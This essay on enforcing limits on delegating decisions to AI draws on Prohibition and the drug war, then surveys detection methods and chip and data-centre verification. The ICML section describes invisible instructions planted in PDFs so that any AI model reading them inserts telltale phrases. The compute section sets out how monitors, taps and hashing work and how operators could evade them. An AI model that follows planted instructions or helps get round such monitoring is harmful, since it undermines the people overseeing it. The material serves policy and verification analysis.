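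In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, but Chief Justice William Taft held that it covers only physical things and places. The agents had attached their wires in the street and in the basement of an office building, without entering anyone's home or office, so he concluded that they had not conducted a search.

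Justice Louis Brandeis replied in dissent that tapping one person's line exposes everyone who calls it. He also predicted that the government would one day be able to reproduce private papers in court without taking them out of the drawer. An inspector who collected people's conversations with AI systems from a company's servers would be doing almost exactly that. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, also dissenting, thought it "a less evil" for some criminals to escape than for the government to profit from its officers' crimes.

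Congress passed a law against wiretapping in 1934, according to Milestone Documents' *Louis D. Brandeis*. The Supreme Court did not overturn the Olmstead ruling until *Katz v. United States* in 1967, as the Bill of Rights Institute's *Olmstead v. United States* explains. The Court's interpretation of the Constitution in a liquor case therefore stood for 34 years after Prohibition ended.

In *The war on alcohol*, McGirr argues that Prohibition set off a pivotal expansion of the federal government and started the modern American penal state, with enforcement that fell hardest on Black, immigrant and poor white communities. Prohibition also influenced the later federal wars on crime, drugs and terror, according to BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of The War on Alcohol by Lisa McGirr*.

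Prison figures support part of her argument. The number of federal prisoners serving more than a year rose from at most 5,268 in 1921 to 14,115 in 1930. The five main federal prisons held 4,296 liquor offenders in 1930, equal to nearly half the increase.

The size of the effect is open to dispute. Drug offenders made up another 22% of the prisoners in those five prisons, and people convicted under a federal car-theft law made up 13%, so the federal government was extending its criminal law in several areas at once. It also grew because of two world wars and the New Deal, and nobody can observe how large it would have become without Prohibition. In the review extracts in Book Marks' *The War on Alcohol*, one reviewer accepts that Prohibition gave birth to big government, while another calls the book "tendentious". The Olmstead case is good evidence that a power can outlast its original purpose,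 but much weaker evidence that Prohibition caused the penal state of later decades.

### Drugs since 1971

The drug war has lasted four times as long as Prohibition and covers most of the world. About 331 million people used drugs in 2024, or 6.2% of those aged 15 to 64, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). That is 34% more people than in 2014. An official of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) said that population growth and better data account for some of the rise. The share of people who use drugs rose by 20%, according to UNODC's *List of findings*.

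Few drug users meet the police in any one year. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* estimates that 5.9 million people had formal contact with the criminal justice system over drug offences in 2024, about two-thirds of them for use or possession. That is roughly one contact for use or possession for every 84 of the world's 331 million drug users. The risk must be higher where all drugs are illegal, because some of these users live in places that allow cannabis. At a yearly risk of one in 84, a penalty would have to be more than 84 times as large as a person's gain from a year of drug use to deter someone who weighed the two.

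Drug use has grown, but it might have grown faster without enforcement. Afghanistan's ban on opium gives a clearer test because it was a sudden change in policy. World opium production in 2025 was more than 70% below its 2022 level, mainly because of the ban, but the number of people using opiates stayed broadly stable. The ban's effect on use is less certain than its effect on production, because the latest estimates of use are for 2024 and traders may still have been selling old stocks.

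Suppliers also invent substances that existing laws do not name. Countries reported 755 new psychoactive substances in 2024, 118 of them for the first time. *Documenting failure, avoiding solutions* (2026), by IDPC, a network that campaigns for drug-law reform, takes this as a sign that illegal markets adapt to police pressure. A limit on delegation that listed forbidden AI products by name would invite the same response, and a developer can release a new model version much faster than a chemist can bring a new drug to market.

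American drug enforcement has been unusually heavy. Police made more than a million drug arrests a year from the 1990s through the 2010s. Drug offenders make up roughly two in five federal prisoners, but a much smaller share in state prisons, which hold most American prisoners. Yet cocaine and heroin cost far less in the 2000s than in the early 1980s, adjusted for inflation and purity. Arrests and imprisonment should raise prices by making dealing riskier, and they may have done so, but not by enough to offset whatever was making the drugs cheaper. The federal effort has since shrunk, with prosecutors bringing 1,118 new drug cases in October 2025, about a third fewer than five years earlier, according to TRAC's *Narcotics/Drugs Prosecutions for October 2025*.

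Drug cases still account for most American wiretaps. U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists drugs as the most serious offence in 887 of 1,735 cases, or 51%, down from 79% in 2015. The true share may be higher, because the large "other" category includes some drug-related offences. The average wiretap ran for 47 days and cost about $93,000, which limits this kind of surveillance to serious suspects. Encryption limits it further, since officers encountered encrypted messages in 525 wiretaps and could not read them in 486.

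From 1992 to 2013 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) collected bulk records of calls from the United States to countries it associated with drug trafficking, eventually more than a hundred. It did not need a judge's approval or any suspicion of the people calling. The records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. The public did not learn of the programme until 2015.

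Drug enforcement has also changed how police enter homes and take property. Because a suspect can flush drugs away in seconds, police often asked for warrants that let them enter without knocking. The Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that a drug investigation does not automatically justify such an entry, but the practice continued. In 2020 police in Louisville, Kentucky, who had obtained a no-knock warrant in a drug investigation, shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home. A firm can also delete its AI records in seconds, so inspectors would be similarly tempted to arrive unannounced.

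Civil forfeiture lets the authorities take cash, cars or houses that they connect with drug dealing, often without convicting the owner. Since 1984, federal agencies have been able to keep much of the money and share it with local police, which gives them a reason to prefer profitable cases. An AI inspectorate funded by its own fines would have the same incentive.

### How far the analogy holds

Drug users and drinkers want the substance itself, and some are addicted. A firm mostly wants the profit from delegating work to AI, so a large enough expected penalty should stop it. It also has bank accounts and premises that a court can reach, a name that customers recognise, and books that tax law already obliges it to keep. A bootlegger could replace a lost still in days, but a supermarket chain can't close and reopen elsewhere under another name. The Wickersham Commission found that the large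 companies with alcohol permits were mostly honest, probably in part because they had a lawful business to lose.

Firms may also inform on their competitors, because a firm that obeys limits on AI loses business to one that breaks them, whereas a drinker loses nothing when someone else drinks. During Prohibition, the brewers' association urged action against breweries that competed unlawfully with honest makers of near-beer. Employees and rejected job applicants may also want to complain, provided they know that an AI system made the decision about them. Rivals will be less helpful once most of them are cheating too, which is another reason for an enforcer to act early.

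The supply of AI is only partly concentrated. Many firms use AI that runs in the data centres of a few large companies, which resemble the fifty industrial alcohol plants. But anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and run it privately. These users resemble home distillers, except that a model, unlike liquor, is not used up.

Other differences make delegation harder to police. Liquor had to be transported, and a still needed space and a steady supply of grain or sugar. When a firm delegates a decision to AI, the only traces are records that the firm controls. Software is also easier to hide than whisky, which was easier to hide than beer. If ease of concealment affects firms' choices as it affected bootleggers' in the 1920s, a limit would push firms from large, well-documented systems towards small private ones that are harder to inspect.

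An agent who found whisky in a speakeasy needed to prove little else, but finding an AI model in an office is evidence of almost nothing, because the firm may be using it lawfully. Medicinal liquor is a closer parallel because its legality depended on a doctor's signature, as the legality of an AI use may depend on a caseworker's sign-off. In one city, a grand jury noticed that liquor prescriptions had risen disproportionately, with no apparent medical reason.

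The most important difference is that partial success achieves less against delegation to AI than against alcohol. Drinkers who give up alcohol become healthier whatever other drinkers do, but if a third of firms stop delegating, the others may take their customers, and much of the benefit will disappear. In the illustrative market where cheating brings a 20% yearly advantage, inspectors must make about 17% of violators comply each year just to stop violations from spreading. The number of people who have formal contact with the world's police and courts over drugs is less than 2% of the number who use them, and many of those people go on using drugs. Enforcing a limit on delegation would mean reaching a share of violators about nine times as large and making every one of them comply.

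A limit on delegating decisions to AI is more feasible to enforce against large firms, which are few, visible and rich enough to fine, than against households, where enforcement is probably out of reach. Prohibition began with wide support and lost much of it when enforcement reached people's homes. A limit on delegation could lose support in the same way if people who wanted a human being to decide their benefit claims found inspectors reading their conversations with a personal AI agent. Exempting private use would leave unprotected whatever influence people lose through their own choices at home, but it would let the enforcer use its inspectors and public support to police the firms and agencies that make decisions for everyone else.

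## Detecting AI use inside firms and by individuals

An enforcer that left households alone would still have to find out which of each firm's decisions an AI system made and whether the people who signed them had really reviewed them, neither of which is visible from outside the firm.

Inspectors could draw on six kinds of evidence, listed here from the least revealing to the most.

| Source | What it can show | How far it intrudes |
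|---|---|---|
| Network records | That the firm's computers contacted an AI service, and how often | Moderately, because they also show what else staff do online |
| Text and behaviour detectors | That AI probably wrote a letter, or that decisions follow a pattern unlikely for a person | Little, if inspectors use only what the firm has already sent out |
| Documents | Contracts with AI suppliers, instructions to staff, case files | Moderately, because the firm has to open its files |
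| Interviews | How staff use a recommendation, if they answer honestly | Considerably, because employees may have to incriminate themselves or their employer |
| Software logs | What the AI recommended, how long a person had the file open and what they changed | Heavily, because they record each employee's work minute by minute, often with customers' private data |
| Whistleblowers | That everyone in the office knows the sign-off is a sham | Little for most staff, but the informant risks their job |

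Network records are of limited use because they don't show why someone used an AI service, and they don't cover models that run on the firm's own machines. Software logs are much better evidence of whether a person reviewed a decision. If a caseworker had a file open for only eight seconds before refusing the claim, she did not read it. If she had it open for six minutes, the log is weaker evidence, because she may have read the file or may have been on the phone.

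### What employers fail to see

Even an honest firm may be unable to give an inspector a full account of its AI use, because its staff use tools it doesn't know about. Between one-fifth and one-third of workers use AI outside their IT department's control, according to a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, reported in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. The survey covered 6,000 employees of large organisations in twelve countries (HRD, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, 66% of office workers said they had used AI for work although they thought their employer did not permit it. Some used their own devices to hide it, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*.

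An MIT study reported by Fortune (2025) found that only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI models, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal ones. These percentages are rough because the study relied on interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. The other two studies come from Lenovo and PagerDuty, which sell technology to employers and may benefit if employers worry about losing control. But all three studies suggest that a company's logs would miss a lot of its employees' AI use.

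Local managers often know more than head office about how staff use AI. In a Cybernews survey of 1,003 American workers, reported by MarketingProfs, 59% used unapproved AI tools and 57% said their direct manager knew and supported it. A chief executive could therefore give an inspector a wrong answer in good faith. Some staff may not know they are breaking a rule. Fortune (2026) reports that 78% of executives want to discipline unapproved use, but only 21% of workers say anyone has ever warned them about AI policy, and 34% do not know which tools their employer has approved.

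Like the adoption figures, these surveys measure the use of AI and not how many decisions it makes.

### Telling AI text from human text

If a firm's records are incomplete, an inspector could look at what the firm produces. AI-text detectors estimate from a document's wording whether AI wrote it. They have become very good at the simplest version of this task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested general AI models and specialised detectors on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram, a commercial detector, did equally well and flagged none of the human texts.

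Detectors are less reliable when AI polishes something a person wrote, which most rules would allow. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took scientific peer reviews written in 2017 or earlier and had AI models correct the grammar and flow without changing the content. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero caught 98.3% and 95.8% of reviews that AI had written entirely, but also labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished ones as AI-written. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3% error rate would mean 2,250 false accusations if every reviewer used AI only for polishing. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule that allows polishing but nothing more.

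Other tests give much higher rates. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran the same two products on 642 summaries of scholarly papers. Neither product flagged any summary from 2013–15, but after an AI model rewrote the summaries to improve the prose, they flagged 38–80%. These rates are probably higher than in the peer-review test because the AI had more freedom to rewrite and because Saha and colleagues counted only "AI" labels, not "mixed" ones. The products also flagged 9–15% of unaltered summaries from 2023–25, though some of the writers may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology summaries and 2% of recent chemistry summaries. If writing style explains part of that gap, inspectors who relied on detectors would investigate some trades far more often than others. Rewriting software can also help real violators escape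 detection.

An enforcer that wants more cases can lower its standard of proof. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that one detector's false positives rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results counted as AI use. The risk of a false flag also grew when each applicant submitted several essays. A firm sends out far more text than an applicant does. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written letter in a thousand, and its errors are independent, a firm that sends a thousand such letters has a 63% chance of at least one false flag.

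The newest models may be able to distinguish polishing from delegation. Desai and colleagues asked them to judge who had the ideas in a text as well as who wrote the words. In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly credited a person with the ideas in 99% of the texts where AI had supplied only the prose. That weakens the conclusion about peer review, which rests on older detectors. Fable 5.2 also recognised 98% of the texts in which a person had written up an AI system's ideas, but five other leading models recognised only 30% to 80%. These texts are closer to the case of a caseworker who puts an AI system's decision into her own words. A short refusal letter, however, contains few ideas to judge, and a price or a ranking contains no prose.

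### Hidden instructions at a scientific conference

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to enforce a small limit on delegation to AI. Its organisers' top priority was that reviewers should not delegate the evaluation of papers or the writing of reviews, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. Some reviewers were banned from using AI altogether, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers who strongly preferred the more permissive rule did not have to follow the ban.

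*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke the rules on using AI. They made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF they put an instruction, invisible to human readers, telling any AI model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer would submit a review containing the two phrases. The chance of picking any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would hardly ever use both by accident.

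The method identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the violators. They estimated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review across the whole conference.

This precision meant that careful violators escaped. In tests, most AI models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove it or rewrite the output. The method was also public for almost the entire review period. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI use, so the rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. These reviewers had accepted the ban voluntarily, and many had a paper of their own at stake.

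An inspector could borrow the idea by sending firms job applications that contain hidden instructions. A telltale phrase in the reply would show that AI had read the application, but not that it had made the decision. That distinction did not matter at ICML, because the rule banned all use of AI. Developers also try to make their models ignore hidden instructions, because criminals use such instructions too.

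### Why rare violations produce mostly false flags

Most detectors make more mistakes than ICML's, and the damage from those mistakes depends on how common violations are. Suppose 2% of a million firms violate a limit, and a detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the other firms. It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 violators and 9,800 of the 980,000 innocent firms, so about 35% of the flagged firms have done nothing wrong.

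If only 0.2% of firms violate the limit, the same detector flags 1,800 violators and 9,980 innocent firms, so about 85% of the flagged firms are innocent. The detector is as accurate as before, but there are fewer violators to find and almost as many innocent firms to flag by mistake. In general, if a share *p* of firms violate the limit, and the detector flags a share *s* of violators and a share *f* of other firms, the proportion of flagged firms that are violators is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

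The false-positive rate *f* matters most when violations are rare. This table keeps the detector's 90% catch rate and uses error rates like those in the text-detection tests.

| Innocent firms wrongly flagged | True and false flags if 2% violate | True and false flags if 0.2% violate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 18,000 and 98 | 1,800 and 100 |
| 1% | 18,000 and 9,800 | 1,800 and 9,980 |
| 3% | 18,000 and 29,400 | 1,800 and 29,940 |

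The best text detectors match the top row of the table only when distinguishing text written entirely by AI from text written entirely by people. Most innocent firms would be using AI lawfully, like the reviewers who used it only to polish their prose, so the bottom row may be closer to what an inspector would face.

An enforcer cannot fairly fine 11,780 firms when 9,980 of them are innocent, so it needs a second check. If that check is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated to the first's, 1,620 violators and about 100 innocent firms will remain flagged. But a second detector run on the same letters will tend to repeat the first one's errors. If one mistakes a formal style for AI writing, the other probably will too. Inspectors therefore need a different kind of evidence, such as software logs, drafts or interviews. Collecting it is more intrusive than any other check, and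 when violations are rare, most of the firms inspected this way would be innocent.

If one inspector can visit 200 firms a year, as in the earlier illustration, visiting every flagged firm would take only 59 inspectors, compared with 5,000 for all one million firms. Most of the burden would fall on innocent firms, which would have to open their records. If firms were wrongly flagged because of their writing style, the same ones would have to open their records every year.

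NeurIPS, another large AI conference, has already used a second check of this kind. In 2026 it rejected 178 position papers, 18.4% of those submitted, because of AI use. It asked for evidence of substantial human engagement in another 123, which risked rejection without it. For cases like these, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. To prove in the same way that she had chosen a job candidate herself, a manager would have to save and hand over her notes.

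An enforcer could instead accept a test that misses most violators but hardly ever accuses an innocent firm. In the earlier market model, where cheating brings a 20% yearly advantage, inspectors have to make about 17% of violators comply each year. A test like ICML's that caught one violator in five would be enough at first. But it would catch the careless ones, and the rest would be harder to find the next year.

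### From chess statistics to cameras

Online chess sites have had to detect computer assistance on a much larger scale. Chess.com analyses about 20 million games a day, according to its guide *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. Its software examines more than 100 features of a person's play and closes the account if the performance is extremely improbable without help. In the first three months of 2025 the company closed about 314,000 accounts for fair-play violations, roughly 85% of them without human review. It keeps its exact methods secret so that cheats cannot adapt.

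The company says its false-positive rate is "intentional", because a much higher standard of proof would leave tens of thousands of cheats playing. It granted about 56 of roughly 28,000 appeals, or 0.2%. That figure is a poor measure of the true error rate, because the company judges the appeals itself, most people whose accounts it closed did not appeal, and an innocent player can hardly prove that no computer helped. In January 2026 it closed 152,000 accounts, or 0.52% of active users, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026), which implies about 29 million active users. If the software wrongly closed the account of one honest player in 10,000 each month, about 2,900 innocent people a month would lose their accounts.

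Losing a chess account is a small punishment, so the company can close one on statistical evidence alone. It wanted better evidence for events with prize money, so it first put some of the players on video calls, and later asked those whose results looked unusually good to join a call before the next event. Since September 2025 every player in a prize event has had to use an app called Proctor, which lets staff see the view from two cameras, the desktop and every running program, and hear the sound in the room. Staff can also ask a player to move a camera around the room.

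*Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, a company's account of its own monitoring app, reports that closures of titled chess players' accounts in prize events fell by half. The company had closed six accounts for violations seen through the app, and it says the video made each case obvious. These figures are early and come from a company promoting its product, but cameras plausibly deter players from consulting a chess program. The company extended the checks from suspects to everyone partly because it thought all players should compete under the same conditions. An AI inspectorate could find that argument persuasive too, since firms it singled out would complain of unfair treatment.

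AI use is easier to detect in chess than in most activities. The site records every move and can compare it with what a computer would play. Hiring has no similar standard, because two competent managers may choose different candidates. Chess players can also avoid the cameras by staying out of prize events, but a firm cannot opt out of the law.

### A court rejects a bedroom scan

Universities use similar software for exams that students take at home. In February 2021 Cleveland State University in Ohio told Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student, that it would check his surroundings before a remote test. He replied that he had confidential tax documents lying around. About two hours after the university's notice, just before the test, the supervisor asked him to show his bedroom on camera. The scan took less than a minute. Other students could see it, and a contractor kept the recording.

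In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled that scanning a student's room before a remote exam was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The university argued that such scans were routine and that the student, Ogletree, could have refused. The judge replied that common use of a technology does not remove the protection of the home. He weighed the student's privacy, the character of the intrusion, the university's interest in honest exams and the effectiveness of the scan, and found that only the interest in honest exams favoured the university. The university had offered little evidence that scans prevent cheating, and students could still consult notes in another room.

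The ruling protected only Ogletree, and a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university’s use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* points out that the ruling also depended on Cleveland State being a public institution. Chess.com is a private company, so the Fourth Amendment does not stop it from demanding a room scan. A government inspectorate would face the same limits as the university. American law protects business premises less than homes, so inspectors would have more freedom in an office, but many employees now make their decisions at home. The inspectorate would also need evidence that its methods work, because a court may consider their effectiveness when deciding whether a search is reasonable.

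### Watching researchers under a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that relies on people more than on detectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits AI training, mainly by monitoring chips. Better algorithms could defeat those limits by making powerful AI possible with fewer chips, so the draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient training methods, alternatives to machine learning and better AI chips.

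Satellites cannot detect research ideas, so the draft provides for surveillance of the people who might have them. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and the researchers' own government could watch the interviews to prevent misconduct. The coalition could monitor where these people live and work, and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Member states would contribute their intelligence services' findings.

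Insiders who reported violations would get legal protection against dismissal, threats and prosecution, and asylum for themselves and their families if they needed it. Confidentiality agreements could not bar them from reporting. If the coalition had credible information about a suspicious site, its governing council could approve a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would face more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the council changed the limit.

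Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do the research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A partial precedent for the draft is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. But the center offered researchers work, which most of them had reason to welcome. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be hard to find.

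### Could the same checks cover ordinary firms?

If each official conducted an illustrative 200 interviews a year, 25 officials could interview all 5,000 company researchers annually, and 350 could interview everyone who attends the conferences. Interviewing three people at each of a million firms would take 15,000 officials. A government could hire that many, but they would learn less from each interview. Colleagues know what a researcher specialises in, and published papers often show it, whereas any office worker can let AI make a decision and may do so dozens of times a day. Tracking where millions of managers live and work would reveal almost nothing about those decisions and would require a register of much of the working population.

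Challenge inspections could not cover many firms either. At 20 inspections a year, it would take 1,390 years to follow up the 27,800 firms that the illustrative detector flags when 2% of firms violate. A treaty's limit would not bind a national inspectorate, but the limit exists because countries fear that foreign inspectors will steal their secrets, and firms would have similar fears about officials who read their files. Embedded auditors are more practical if the enforcer reserves them for a few dozen institutions whose decisions affect millions of people, such as benefits agencies and the largest banks.

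Whistleblower protection would transfer best. It needs no register of suspects, and a caseworker knows whether her colleagues read the files themselves. But the surveys of unapproved AI use suggest that many employees and managers would have to report something they also do, so the law would need to protect informants who had taken part in the breach. Rewards might persuade more of them to come forward.

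Informants' anonymity is also becoming harder to promise. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, and it named the correct author of 55% from the text alone. It recognised the style of people whose other writing it had probably seen in training. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it described as completely unknown to it, so a clerk who has published nothing is safer. But her employer has years of her emails and could use a model to compare them with a leaked complaint. An enforcer could reduce the risk by taking reports by telephone or on a form with fixed answers, and by never showing the firm the informant's own words.

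## Monitoring chips and data centres

Detectors, logs and interviews all depend on what a firm writes, keeps or admits. An enforcer could instead monitor the hardware, because an AI system must run on a chip to rank an applicant or assess a claim. Most plans for verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it, start with this hardware.

The plans concern compute, which means both the specialised chips that AI runs on and the work those chips do. Developers use compute for training, which makes a model by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Everyone else uses it for inference, running the finished model to get an answer. Most of the plans are meant to limit training, but delegation happens during inference.

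### Why enforcers start with chips

The computing needed to train a leading model has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). That is about a millionfold increase. The equipment takes up space and draws power, so an inspector can find it more easily than data or algorithms, which fit on a portable drive.

Few companies design or manufacture AI chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander names Nvidia and Huawei as examples of designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as examples of manufacturers. Most of the chips go to data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce.

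### How a monitoring system would work

The system begins with a register in which factories record every chip they make, and buyers report where they install it and whether they resell it. For chips already sold, investigators would have to use the makers' customer records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to confirm a chip's location. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, if the owners let them in. Alternatively, the chip could prove its location remotely, for example by responding to a coded message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server.

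The owners then move their chips to a limited number of inspected sites. Inspectors count the chips, check the total against the register and look for cables that are not on the plans.

At each site, inspectors attach taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The volume of traffic alone is a good clue to what the chips are doing. In ordinary training, groups of chips keep sending each other large updates to the model, while inference mostly involves receiving short prompts and sending short answers. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and inspectors limit each cabinet of chips to sending 10 megabytes a second. Sending one full update would take about 28 hours, and training needs many thousands of updates. Developers can compress updates or send them less often, so the limit would slow training but might not stop it.

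Inspectors could also measure the electric current that chips draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current drawn by a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (inference and idling) and used it to flag anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. When he hid training by alternating it with inference, continuous monitoring caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

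The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, but at that rate a site with a monitor on each of its 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A dishonest operator could also train a model while inspectors were recording the supposedly permitted work. Kimpson found that the monitor could then miss hidden training.

To check exactly what ran, inspectors need records that the operator cannot alter later. A hash can provide this. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file of any length. Changing one comma in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An operator can therefore commit to a file by handing over its hash, without showing the file to anyone.

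Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre, using taps on every wire to the outside. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar scheme, in which the inspector receives only signed hashes and the operator keeps the readable data, including business secrets and customers' messages.

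Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and the operator has to produce the matching data. A sealed computer with no outside connection checks the data against the hashes, then runs the declared model on the recorded prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. If the operator was secretly doing something else, the two should differ. The computer reports only what both sides agreed in advance, such as "pass" or "fail". MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adopts this method, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup. These let an operator prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data.

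Much of this equipment does not exist yet in a form that a treaty could use. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists open engineering problems, such as whether the light in an optical cable needs amplifying after a tap splits it, and whether factories could make enough taps in time. IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending in 2026 that government and industry build a first fully verifiable data centre. Alexander expects the technology to take one or two years. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, surveys the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) and concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

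### MIRI's draft agreement

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods. Smaller runs are exempt from these requirements.

Under the agreement, nobody could keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for larger collections using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use and tips from insiders. They would have to look for chips bought before the agreement too, because there are enough of them to train a dangerous model even if every new chip is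 controlled. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. An owner who kept to the limit of 16 chips and ran them at half that speed could reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks, breaking the monitoring rule unnoticed. Reaching 10^24, which would break the ban, would take about four years.

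The safety margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10^24-operation model in less than two months. Without the draft's restrictions on research, they expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that any monitoring that wasn't draconian would last only a few years.

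Under the draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips and check whether they were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant features on the chips could later reduce the number of visits. People could keep using existing AI, which Scher and colleagues consider a benefit worth preserving. They write that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures".

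### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out a proposal called Plan A as a fictional history of the next fourteen years. Its six authors recommend the plan but do not forecast that governments will follow it. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Training continues under a ceiling on AI capability that both countries raise together.

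Both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each could send auditors to inspect the other's work. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to train military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them at any time. Until that software was ready, the governments would use cruder off switches.

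After 2030, Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies would instead have to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough chips could build comparable ones.

Users' privacy would depend on how much computing power served them. According to a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan sets three worldwide caps.

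| What happens to users' data | Cap, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Companies keep nothing ("zero data retention") | 100 thousand |
| Zero retention is "probabilistic", which presumably means that companies keep a random part | 100 million |
| No promise of zero retention | 100 billion |

If all three tiers were full, 99.9% of the computing would come with no promise that companies would delete anything. The shares would differ while the world had fewer chips, because 100 million H100-equivalents would be a larger part of the total.

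### What a chip cannot reveal about a decision

Both designs could probably detect a large, forbidden training run because it needs so many operations, but a delegated decision needs far fewer. Suppose the benefits agency uses a model with 100 billion weights. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so processing a claim file of 5,000 tokens takes about 10^15 operations. The smallest training run that MIRI's draft bans would use about as many operations as processing a billion such files.

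At half speed, the 16 unmonitored chips could in theory process about 690,000 files a day, the workload of more than 8,600 caseworkers handling 80 files a day each. Real systems would be slower, but even at a tenth of that rate, the agency could replace 860 caseworkers without using a monitored site. Plan A's 98.5% target has the same weakness, because the remaining 1.5% of chips could make an enormous number of decisions even if they are too few to win a race in training.

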